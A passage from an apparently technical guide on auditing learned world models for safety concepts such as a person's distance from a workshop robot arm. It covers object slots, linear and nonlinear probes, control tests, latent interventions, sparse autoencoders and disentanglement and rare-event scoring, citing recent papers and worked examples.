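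The researchers' own system, iSEE, detects when the attention a slot receives drops below its earlier values. It then freezes the slot's appearance and estimates the hidden object's movement separately. This raised the rate at which objects returned to their correct slots to 86 per cent. The workshop claim covers people whom the camera has seen within the last second, so short occlusions matter most. For occlusions lasting 0.2 to 1 second, SlotContrast achieved 63 per cent and iSEE 95 per cent. On real driving footage, iSEE returned only 48 per cent of cars to their slots, and a slot could still attach to a similar-looking object.

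If two slots swapped the people they track, this would not affect the speed rule. The danger is that a slot switches from a colleague hidden behind a cabinet to the cabinet itself, leaving the model with no record of the colleague.

### Concepts that are not objects

Some safety concepts do not correspond to a single object. Contact, for example, is a relation between two objects, so its readout must use a pair of slots, and eight slots form 28 pairs. Zidan and colleagues point out that modelling interactions between pairs scales poorly, and that object-centric models assume the environment divides cleanly into separate entities.

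Spilled liquid is harder to assign to a single slot because it spreads, splits and reflects its surroundings, so its pixels also depend on other objects. A model may treat a puddle as part of the floor, but Nishimoto and Matsubara's model stores the background in a latent variable that never changes over time, so that variable cannot represent a new puddle. Whether an exit is blocked depends on a door, an obstacle and the width of the free floor between them, and an auditor has no particular reason to expect a model to give empty floor its own slot. For such concepts, the auditor has to write a function of several slots or fit a readout to the whole latent state.

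### Pretrained segmentation as an alternative

Developers can also take objects from a pretrained segmentation model instead of learning them through slots. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) builds object representations from such a model's masks, and notes a chronic lack of scalable benchmarks for the field's main aims. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) say that the difficulty of dividing realistic scenes into objects is a major barrier to using their slot-based system in the real world.

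*SCOUT* (2026) shows what easily auditable object slots could look like. It combines a pretrained segmentation model with depth images and describes each object with seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for the probability that it exists. It also keeps slots for objects that may be hidden. In the workshop, an engineer could calculate the distance from the arm's base to the nearest side of a person's box without fitting a readout. If the box encloses the whole person, its shape can only make the person seem closer than they are, which is the safer error.

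Labels help with tracking too. On the driving footage, a tracker trained with boxes, identities and visibility labels was still following the right car after 87 per cent of occlusions, compared with 48 per cent for iSEE. Labelled data are therefore probably worth the cost for tracking people near a robot arm.

The segmentation model is a neural network and can miss people, as the Fraunhofer detector did, but an auditor can test it on labelled images without involving the world model. The seven numbers also do not include speed or posture. To predict two seconds ahead, the world model would need to derive these from earlier frames or from further latent variables, which would again need a readout.

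## Training and testing concept probes

Few world models store a distance in a labelled number, so an auditor usually has to fit a readout to examples. The standard tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict a concept from the latent state while the world model itself stays frozen. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. In the workshop it has 512 weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and ridge regression picks the values that minimise

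$$\sum_t \bigl(c(s_t) - w^\top z_t - b\bigr)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term adds up the squared differences between measured and predicted distances. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise. A computer can fit the probe in seconds. Most of the effort goes into choosing the data and ruling out other explanations for a good score.

### Collecting and splitting the data

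The auditor first records latent states together with the true values of the concept. These values are easy to get from games and simulators. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, read the ball and paddle positions in two Atari games from the console's memory. In the workshop, the depth scanners supply the distances. The recordings must also cover the situations the claim is about, which everyday footage may not do. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of random commands so that their test data would cover a broad range of states. Suppose the workshop auditor records 500 approaches of about 30 seconds each, or 150,000 frames.

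All frames from the same approach must go into the same set, either training or test, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If the auditor shuffled all 150,000 frames and held out a fifth of them, almost every test frame would have a near-copy in the training set, and the probe could score well by matching backgrounds and clothing. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports this mistake from an early test of a JEPA world model, in which a velocity probe scored an $R^2$ of about 0.86 purely because neighbouring frames were on both sides of the split.

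Leakage between training and test frames does not always change the result. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026), a linear probe for position scored 0.998 with a random split of frames and still scored at least 0.9975 on trajectories that were not in its training data. An auditor cannot know beforehand which concepts can be probed this accurately on new trajectories, so splitting by episode is the safe default. The training and test sets should also contain different people, since a probe could otherwise rely on details it was trained on, such as one person's orange vest.

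### Choosing a layer and a type of probe

The world model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained and tested. If they could change, fitting the probe would add distance information to the latent state, and the result would describe a different model.

A large encoder has dozens of layers, and a concept may be readable in only some of them. Researchers often probe every layer and report the best result. An auditor who wants to probe the model's predictions has fewer options, because a rollout contains only the latent states that the dynamics predict. If the encoder's middle layers represent the distance to a person but its output does not, a probe on those layers cannot show where the model predicts that person will be in two seconds.

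*Sub-JEPA* (2026) explains why researchers commonly fit two probes. A linear probe measures whether a variable is directly accessible in the latent state, and a small neural network tests whether the information is present, even in a nonlinear form. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that the two can give different results by passing the exact state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information. Nonlinear probes still recovered the state perfectly, but linear probes recovered it poorly.

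The workshop claim specifies a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. This network has 32,897 adjustable numbers, compared with 513 for the weighted sum, so it can find more than the weighted sum can, but it can also do more of the computation itself. The auditor chooses settings such as $\alpha$ on a separate group of approaches and uses the test approaches only once, at the end.

### Ruling out other explanations

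A probe can learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They worked with language models and gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Only a probe that memorised the labels could do well on this control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

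$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with 97 per cent accuracy on grammatical categories and 92 per cent on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its accuracy would be little evidence about the language model.

Video frames do not recur the way words do, so memorised labels are no help on new footage. Researchers who probe world models use other controls:

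| Control | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels: each latent state gets the distance from some other frame | Test data leaked into the training set, or the code has a bug |
| Untrained network: the same architecture with random weights | The architecture and the probe are enough, and training added little |
| Raw pixels: the probe reads the image directly | The concept is easy to read from the image |

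Testing a probe with shuffled labels is not enough on its own. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of physics in video generators, used probes to read the positions of objects from a generator whose main network had random weights. A linear probe scored an $R^2$ of 0.388 and a small neural network scored 0.769, although both scored about zero with shuffled labels. The random network still received its input from a trained image compressor and evidently passed on much of the position information. Nonlinear probes narrowed the gap between random and trained networks, so the untrained control matters most for the more powerful probe. One set of random weights may also be unusual. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used five sets for one of its encoders.

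### Intervening on the latent state

A good score on new approaches shows that the distance is readable, but the dynamics may still ignore it. To find out, the auditor can change the latent state and see whether the predictions change as they should. The usual edit is

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the size of the push. The push changes a linear probe's reading by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$. If $\lVert w\rVert$ is 0.5 metres per unit, a push of −3 lowers the reading from 3.0 to 1.5 metres.

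The probe's reading falls by arithmetic, whatever the world model does, so the fall is not evidence about the model. The auditor has to run the dynamics forward from both $z$ and $z'$ and compare the rollouts. Decoded images or an independently fitted probe should show that, in the rollout from $z'$, the person starts 1.5 metres closer and then moves plausibly, in a room with the same lighting. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* also requires the result to differ from the results of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

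The direction of the push matters too. In the earlier example with $z_1 = p + b$ and $z_2 = b$, pushing along the best probe's weights, $w = (1, -1)$, raised the proximity $p$ but also lowered the brightness $b$. Sadeghi and Becker cite a standard correction, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the latent states. If $p$ and $b$ are independent with variance 1, then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

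which changes proximity alone. The correction fails when the factors occur together. With a correlation of 0.5 between $p$ and $b$, $\Sigma w$ becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, and each unit of added proximity brings half a unit of added brightness. Staged recordings in which the two vary independently would solve this.

### Two Atari world models

Zhang followed most of this procedure on two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, for the games Breakout and Pong. IRIS represents each image as 16 discrete tokens, while DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise step by step. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and fitted linear and nonlinear probes to every layer of IRIS and every stage of DIAMOND. The table gives the best $R^2$ for Breakout.

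| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

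The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a linear probe recovers both equally well from raw pixels. The ball's position is better evidence that the models extract information, although its vertical position is hard to recover with either probe. In Pong, where the image is simpler, linear probes tracked the ball with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

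The choice of layer hardly mattered for IRIS. Probes on its image tokeniser scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten transformer layers raised this only to 0.85. But one of DIAMOND's later stages scored −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one, so an auditor who tried only linear probes there would have wrongly concluded that the information was missing.

The controls are weaker evidence than they look, because the control probes seem to have overfitted. They scored near −1.2, while a probe that always returned the average would score about zero. With a stronger penalty on the weights, they might have scored higher on the pixels and the untrained network. Zhang also doesn't state whether the five-fold cross-validation kept frames from the same episode in the same fold.

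Zhang then pushed the states in one of IRIS's middle layers along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. This is weak evidence, because a larger push in almost any direction would change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

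### Physical variables in video encoders

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which probes can read physical variables. They probed V-JEPA 2 in three sizes and VideoMAE-v2, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden patches of video. One task was to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. For V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from chance, about 50 per cent, to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the encoder. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, which a world model's dynamics would normally use.

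The finer measurements used 392 short rendered videos of a rolling ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became readable only a third of the way through the network. An auditor should therefore test speed and direction separately, because a person walking towards the arm at 1.5 metres a second has the same speed as one walking away. In videos with several objects, the transition came at the same depth, but the $R^2$ for a single object's velocity stayed below 0.4.

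Direction was also spread over many units. To measure this, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, removed everything along its weights from the activations $X$, fitted another probe to what remained, and so on:

$$X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)} - X^{(k)} Q_k Q_k^\top,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $k$-th probe's weights. Around the transition, they had to remove roughly 40 to 50 dimensions before direction was no longer readable, and near the output up to 80. This affects how auditors interpret a failed intervention. If an engineer removes one direction from the latent state and the predictions stay the same, the model may simply be using one of the remaining copies.

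Editing the direction of motion took a similar number of dimensions. The team tried to make 103 test videos register as motion at 90 degrees, and checked the result with a separate probe fitted to activations that were not used to design the edit. Before the edit, this probe's readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Edits based on one to five probes left errors above 50 degrees, while an edit based on 20 probes reduced the error to 11.9 degrees. The separate probe provides much stronger evidence than rereading the edited probe, but it still measures only the encoder's state and does not show that the model would predict a ball rolling in the new direction.

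In another intervention, they changed the computation instead of the state by blocking attention between nearby patches in the layers around the transition. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78.3 to 61.7 per cent, while accuracy at classifying still images barely changed. This is good evidence that these layers compute motion from local comparisons.

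### Steering VideoMAE with a concept vector

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to control how plausible the smaller VideoMAE-base rates a video. Alam used 360 possible and impossible videos of the same kind. A linear probe was most accurate at layer 5 of 12, where it reached 70.1 per cent. Its weight vector, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector. Adding five times this vector to the states at layer 5 raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.0, and subtracting it lowered the probability to nearly zero. Adding the vector at any of layers 6 to 11 had no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that the relevant physics is located at layer 5 and earlier.

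The design does not support that conclusion. The probability comes from the same layer-5 probe that supplied the vector, so adding the vector had to raise it. Changes after layer 5 could not affect a reading taken at layer 5, so they were bound to show no effect. Probe accuracy was almost as high at layer 0 (69.8 per cent), which is further reason to doubt that layer 5 is special. VideoMAE-base has no plausibility output that could serve as an independent check. Decoding the edited states into video, which Alam suggests as future work, would be a real test.

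In language models, a probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into features and compared those important only to a probe with those important to both the probe and the model. Removing the shared features changed the model's output far more often, while removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

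### Correlates

A probe may pass every control and still track something that only accompanies the concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot controllers, gives the example of a probe for the target object's position. If the target in the training data is always a red mug, the probe may return the mug's position whatever the target is. The paper therefore distinguishes weak decodability, which means low error on new data of the same kind, from strong decodability, which also requires the same probe to work on deliberately changed inputs without retraining.

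Suppose the workshop already has a safety scanner that slows the arm whenever anyone comes close. The arm would then be slow whenever someone is near in the recorded footage, so a probe could estimate the person's distance largely from the arm's speed. It would still do well on held-out recordings of people approaching. But if the workshop later removed the scanner and relied on the probe, the arm would no longer slow down when someone approached, and the probe would wrongly infer from its speed that nobody was near.

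Only staged recordings can show whether a probe for a nearby person is actually responding to the robot arm's speed. The auditor could run the arm at full speed with a mannequin beside it, and slowly in an empty room. Changing the scene's appearance is another useful test. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* fits probes to images in one visual style and evaluates them in another, and a workshop could run a similar test with new floor mats or overalls.

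### New combinations of familiar factors

Even a probe that reads the right thing may fail when familiar factors combine in a new way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trace this to superposition, in which a network stores more factors than it has dimensions. Let $p$ be the nearness of a person, $\ell$ the brightness of a lamp and $t$ the nearness of a trolley, each between 0 and 1, with at most two above zero at any time. Suppose the model stores them in only two numbers:

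$$y_1 = p - 0.7t, \qquad y_2 = \ell - 0.7t.$$

In the training footage, people and trolleys each appear with the lamp on, but never together. A probe that reports a nearby person whenever $y_1 > 0.5$ is always right on this footage, because $y_1$ equals $p$ when there is no trolley and is never positive when there is only a trolley and a lamp. If a person later stands close to the arm ($p = 0.9$) next to a trolley ($t = 0.8$) with the lamp off, the model stores $(0.34, -0.56)$, and the probe reports nobody because $y_1$ is below 0.5.

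The stored numbers still contain the information. If no factor can be negative and at most two are active, only $p = 0.9$ and $t = 0.8$ fit them. Finding these values requires a method that uses how the model stores each factor to search for the smallest set of factors that explains each new state. Linear readouts need many more dimensions to work reliably. For a million possible concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000.

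One set of simulations withheld certain combinations of factors from training. With up to 500 factors, linear probes were about 83 per cent accurate on the withheld combinations. A search-based method that had to learn how the factors were stored reached 92 per cent, and a version that was given this information reached about 97 per cent. With thousands of factors, the first version failed to learn how they were stored and was less accurate than the probes.

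This evidence comes from synthetic data. The team also tested two language models, but only on familiar combinations of concepts, because no public data set of natural text withholds known combinations. Nobody knows how often world models fail in this way. An auditor can check a particular probe by removing every approach with, say, a crouching person beside a trolley from the training set and then testing on those approaches. If the error grows too large, the final training set must include such cases or the claim's domain must exclude them. Covering every combination is hard, since ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024.

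### Looking for concepts without labels

Everything so far requires labels. Without them, researchers can search the latent states for recurring patterns and try to name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector $x$ from the model as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Leaving out a normalisation step, a common version is

$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_d h + b_d .$$

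ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest of the rest. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible, and researchers hope that each unit will then represent one recognisable thing.

Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, applied a sparse autoencoder to V-JEPA 2 features from 5,000 eight-second clips filmed by people wearing cameras. Its dictionary had 16,384 units, of which 32 could be active for each patch of video. Two linear classifiers, one using these units and the other using the original features, predicted whether an object changed state during a clip. The first ranked a clip with a change above one without 75.1 per cent of the time, and the second did so 70.2 per cent of the time. The comparison used a single data split, and the classifiers were trained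 differently and had very different numbers of inputs.

Naming the units was harder. Tjitrahardja watched five clips for each of the ten units that responded most strongly around the moment of change. Five units could be tentatively described, most clearly as a hand shifting its hold on an object or moving it, while the other five remained ambiguous. The process still relied on labels, because annotations of the moment of change determined which units to examine.

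In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on three driving world models. They compared ordinary units with blocks of up to four dimensions, which suit concepts such as direction that do not fit on a single line. They needed 300 labelled road images to name the units and blocks. They then measured how well the best single unit or block marked out cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. The highest average across the four was about 0.35, where 1 is perfect. With the team's own method, roads scored 0.67 and the other three averaged only about 0.24.

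The team also edited two of the blocks in one of the models, and in each case the planned route no longer led to a simulated collision. The planned route is a better outcome measure than a probe's reading because it concerns what the system would do. But the team chose the edits by searching on the same two scenes, and the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations. Changes that large could alter a plan even if the blocks don't have the meanings the team gave them.

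Discrete codes replace each vector with the nearest entry in a short list. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) fitted an eight-entry list to V-JEPA 2's output and gave each video its most frequent entry. Only five of the eight entries were used. The entries differed significantly between pairs of activities, but they carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of the one bit needed to identify which of the two activities a video showed. Nearly all the archery videos and about 90 per cent of the bowling videos received the same entry. Liu used this pair to study grip angle, although archery and bowling differ in many other ways, and accepts that an entry has no intrinsic meaning.

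Developers can also build sparsity into the world model itself. In *LpWM* (2026), the set of active units indicated the kind of motion, and the sizes of their activations tracked its continuous details. Someone still has to work out which kind of motion each set of units represents.

In the workshop, an unlabelled search is most useful for finding things nobody thought to test. The auditor could list the units that respond most during approaches and watch the clips that activate them. A unit that responds whenever the arm slows down would point to the scanner problem, and the auditor could then stage the recordings to check for it. Failing to find a unit for people would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent them, because Tjitrahardja's dictionary reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in V-JEPA 2's features, and a rare concept such as a hand at the edge of the image could easily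 be in the other 29 per cent.

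## Scoring the match between a latent variable and a concept

After fitting a probe, an auditor still has to choose a score for the match, and researchers have proposed more than a dozen. The scores measure different grades of match, so the same latent state can get 1 on one score and 0 on another.

The scores can differ widely, as they do for the earlier model with the 45-degree rotation. That model stores distance $z_1$ and lighting $z_2$, two independent standard Gaussians, as $u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $u_2 = (-z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt 2$.

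### R² and the mean correlation coefficient

The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, compares a readout's squared errors with those of always guessing the average $\bar c$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (c_t - q_t)^2}{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)^2}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the true value in frame $t$ and $q_t$ is the reading. In the example, a linear readout recovers the distance exactly, so $R^2$ is 1. The score measures whether the concept lies along a linear direction if the readout is linear, or whether some computable function recovers it if the readout is more powerful.

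An $R^2$ is of little use for judging safety until the auditor converts it into an error in metres. The typical error is $\sigma\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true distances. If $\sigma$ is 1 metre, an $R^2$ of 0.99 means a typical error of 0.1 metres, which equals the error limit in the workshop claim. The same error would give an $R^2$ of only 0.84 on a test set where $\sigma$ is 0.25 metres.

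The mean correlation coefficient gives each of the $K$ factors a latent variable of its own and averages the correlations, using the pairing $\pi$ that makes the average highest:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^K \left|\operatorname{corr}(z_k, u_{\pi(k)})\right|.$$

Every correlation in the example has magnitude $1/\sqrt 2$, so the score is 0.71. The score measures whether single variables match single concepts. A version that uses ranks instead of values also gives a high score to a variable that consistently rises or consistently falls as the concept increases, even if the relationship is curved.

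*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses the mean correlation coefficient for single variables and $R^2$ for groups of variables. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers on recovering latent variables and found that 25 used the mean correlation coefficient, nine used $R^2$ and two used the disentanglement scores described below.

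### Information gaps and importance scores

Mutual information, $I(u; z) = H(z) - H(z \mid u)$, is the amount by which knowing $u$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about $z$. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap, which compares the two latent variables that are most informative about each factor:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{I(u_{j_k}; z_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(u_j; z_k)}{H(z_k)}.$$

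Here $u_{j_k}$ is the most informative variable for factor $k$. In practice, researchers estimate these quantities by sorting the values into bins, often 20. For two Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12 \log_2(1 - \rho^2)$. Therefore $u_1$ and $u_2$ each carry 0.5 bits about the distance, and the gap is 0. The SAP score is the gap between the two best variables' prediction scores. Each variable alone predicts the distance with an $R^2$ of 0.5, so the SAP score is also 0.

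A gap of 0 can also mean that the latent variables carry no information about the concept. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that both scores fall to zero as the latent variables become uninformative. An auditor who sees a low gap should check $R^2$ before attributing it to a mixture.

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed three separate scores in 2018. An auditor fits a readout for each factor and records how much it relies on each of the $L$ latent variables. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of variable $i$ for predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1, and let $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$. Then

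$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^K P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^L R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}, \qquad I_j = 1 - \mathbb E[\ell(z_j, \hat z_j)],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error. Disentanglement, $D$, is high if each latent variable matters for only one factor. Completeness, $C$, is high if each factor needs only one latent variable. Informativeness, $I$, is high if the readout is accurate. The overall $D$ gives more weight to important variables, while the overall $C$ and $I$ are plain averages.

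In the example, the readouts for distance and lighting both put equal weight on $u_1$ and $u_2$, so every importance is 0.5. Disentanglement and completeness are both $1 + 2 \times 0.5\log_2 0.5 = 0$, while informativeness is 1. But if 32 variables each tracked only the distance, disentanglement could be perfect while completeness was low.

Eastwood and colleagues later added explicitness, $E$, which measures how simple a readout can be and still recover a factor:

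$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell^b - \ell^*)}.$$

They plot a readout's error against its capacity, from the simplest $\kappa_1$ to the most powerful $\kappa_T$. $A$ is the area between this curve and the lowest error reached, $\ell^b$ is the error of a baseline guess, and $\ell^*$ is the best possible error. If the simplest readout is linear, $I = E = 1$ means recovery up to a linear mixture, as in the example. Recovering single variables also requires $D = C = 1$, a suitable measure of importance, and equal numbers of variables and factors.

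### Scores based on interventions

The FactorVAE score tests what happens when one factor stays fixed. The auditor collects scenes with the same value $a$ of factor $k$, lets everything else vary, and finds the latent variable that varies least relative to its usual variance:

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j \mid z_k = a)}{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}.$$

A simple classifier guesses from $j^*$ which factor stayed fixed, and its accuracy is the score. In the rotated model, fixing either factor halves the variance of both latent variables, so the classifier is right half the time, which is chance. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) suggests rescaling such scores so that chance counts as 0.

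The interventional robustness score does the reverse. It keeps one factor fixed, changes the others and measures how far a latent variable shifts. It divides the largest shift by the largest shift when no factor is fixed, and subtracts the result from 1. If both factors range over two standard deviations either side of their averages, $u_1$ can shift by up to 1.41 with the distance fixed and up to 2.83 with neither factor fixed, so the score is 0.5.

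Both scores change the scene and observe the latent state. To test edits, an auditor has to change the latent state and observe the result. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, define the selectivity of an edit as

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{ij}|},$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in concept $j$ after an edit aimed at concept $i$. Their independence score instead divides by the changes in concept $i$ from edits aimed at other concepts. Raising $u_1$ by 1 raises both the distance and the lighting by 0.71 standard deviations. The selectivity is 1, so the side effect is as large as the intended effect.

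| Score | Grade of match | Separate variables | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear $R^2$ | Linear direction | 1 | 1 |
| Mean correlation coefficient | One variable | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mutual information gap | One variable per concept | 1 | 0 |
| Disentanglement | One concept per variable | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness | One variable per concept | 1 | 0 |
| Informativeness | Depends on the readout | 1 | 1 |
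| FactorVAE score, rescaled | One variable | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional robustness | One concept per variable | 1 | 0.5 |
| Selectivity of an edit | Edits to one variable | No upper limit | 1 |

### Monitors and controllers

A monitor only has to read the distance, so the relevant result is the $R^2$ of 1. The zeros for disentanglement and the information gap are no reason to reject it.

The zeros do matter for a controller that changes one factor by changing one variable. Suppose it lowers $u_1$ by 1.41 to predict what would happen if the person stood a metre closer. The edit also darkens the room by 100 lux, so the model predicts the wrong scene. Lowering $u_1$ by 0.71 and raising $u_2$ by 0.71 would change only the distance. A low disentanglement score therefore rules out editing single variables, but an auditor with labels for both factors may still find a direction that changes one factor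 alone.

### Yes-or-no concepts

Accuracy is a poor score for rare events. Suppose somebody is within reach of the arm in 0.1 per cent of frames. In a million frames, about 28 hours of footage, 1,000 are then dangerous. A readout that never reports danger is 99.9 per cent accurate. Compare it with a detector that reports 950 of the dangerous frames and 9,990 of the safe ones:

| | Never reports danger | Detector |
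|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Recall: share of dangerous frames reported | 0% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate: share of safe frames reported | 0% | 1% |
| Precision: share of reports that are right | Undefined | 8.7% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the rates for dangerous and safe frames | 50% | 97% |

The detector is less accurate but far more useful. Its false alarms would slow the arm unnecessarily for about 17 minutes in 28 hours, which may be acceptable. If each alarm called a supervisor instead, the low precision would be a serious problem, since more than nine in ten calls would be false. Correlation is also misleading here. The detector's output correlates at only 0.29 with the true label, so a mean correlation coefficient would make the detector look poor.

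Carbonneau and colleagues describe a score for categories based on the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a dangerous frame gets a higher reading than a safe one. A constant readout gets 0.5. The area summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, so the auditor must also report recall and false alarms at the threshold the controller will use. The auditor should also report recall by approach. If the 1,000 dangerous frames came from 20 approaches of 50 frames each, the 50 missed frames could all come from one approach, in which the detector missed the person in every frame.

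Some readouts return a probability of danger, $q$. Such a readout is calibrated if

$$P(\text{danger} \mid q = p) = p,$$

so that 2 per cent of the frames with a reading of 2 per cent are dangerous. A common summary sorts frames into groups by their reading, compares the average reading in each group with the share of dangerous frames, and averages the differences by group size. Safe frames can swamp this average. Suppose 10,000 of the million frames have readings near 2 per cent, but 500 of them are dangerous. The readout understates the danger by a factor of 2.5 in a group that contains half of all dangerous frames, yet this adds only 0.0003 to the average. The auditor should show the groups separately. Calibration is not enough either, because a readout that always returned 0.1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated and useless.

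When the concept is a distance, errors near the decision threshold matter most. Suppose a readout has a typical error of 0.03 metres in 99 per cent of frames, but overestimates by 0.25 metres in the 1 per cent where someone is 0.7 to 1.1 metres away. If the true distance has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the readout's $R^2$ is still above 0.998. But when a person is 0.8 metres away, the readout gives 1.05 metres, and a controller that slows the arm at 1.0 metre would not slow it. An auditor should therefore report the largest overestimates in a band around the threshold, separately from the overall error.

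### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues studied more than 14,000 image models and found that most scores ranked the models similarly on images of simple flat shapes, but agreed only mildly on several other data sets. Of two models that looked about equally disentangled, one had the higher information gap (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower disentanglement score (0.77 against 0.94). One reason is that the information gap falls when a factor is spread over several variables, but not when one variable holds several factors.

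Such differences can change which model a developer picks. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of a variational autoencoder on each of two data sets and ranked them by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were negatively correlated. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar disagreement on rendered 3D shapes, where one method came first on the disentanglement and FactorVAE scores and another came first on the information gap and SAP.

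A disentanglement score also depends on the type of readout, and is almost uninterpretable unless the readout is reported with it. Eastwood and colleagues scored the raw pixels of robot-arm photographs. Disentanglement was 0.22 when they measured importance with a neural network and 0.84 with a random forest, a set of decision trees. With the random forest, the pixels far outscored a model trained to separate the factors, which got 0.39.

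Intervention-based scores can fail as well. In *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), a rotated representation got 0.34 on the FactorVAE score, about the same as random numbers did, but 0.96 on the older BetaVAE score. The BetaVAE score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts which factor was held fixed from how much each latent variable changes. As Carbonneau and colleagues explain, the classifier can recognise a factor from a combination of variables, so mixing the variables doesn't necessarily lower its accuracy.

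Angles cause a different problem. A model may store the direction someone is walking as a sine and a cosine, which avoids a jump between 359 and 0 degrees. For this kind of encoding, Carbonneau and colleagues measured an information gap of 0 and, with a random forest, a disentanglement score of 1. An auditor has no reason to penalise the encoding, since the two numbers describe one concept and nothing else.

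### Criticism from 2025 and 2026

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on artificial representations of known quality. No score passed every test, and several of the failures are likely to occur in a workshop.

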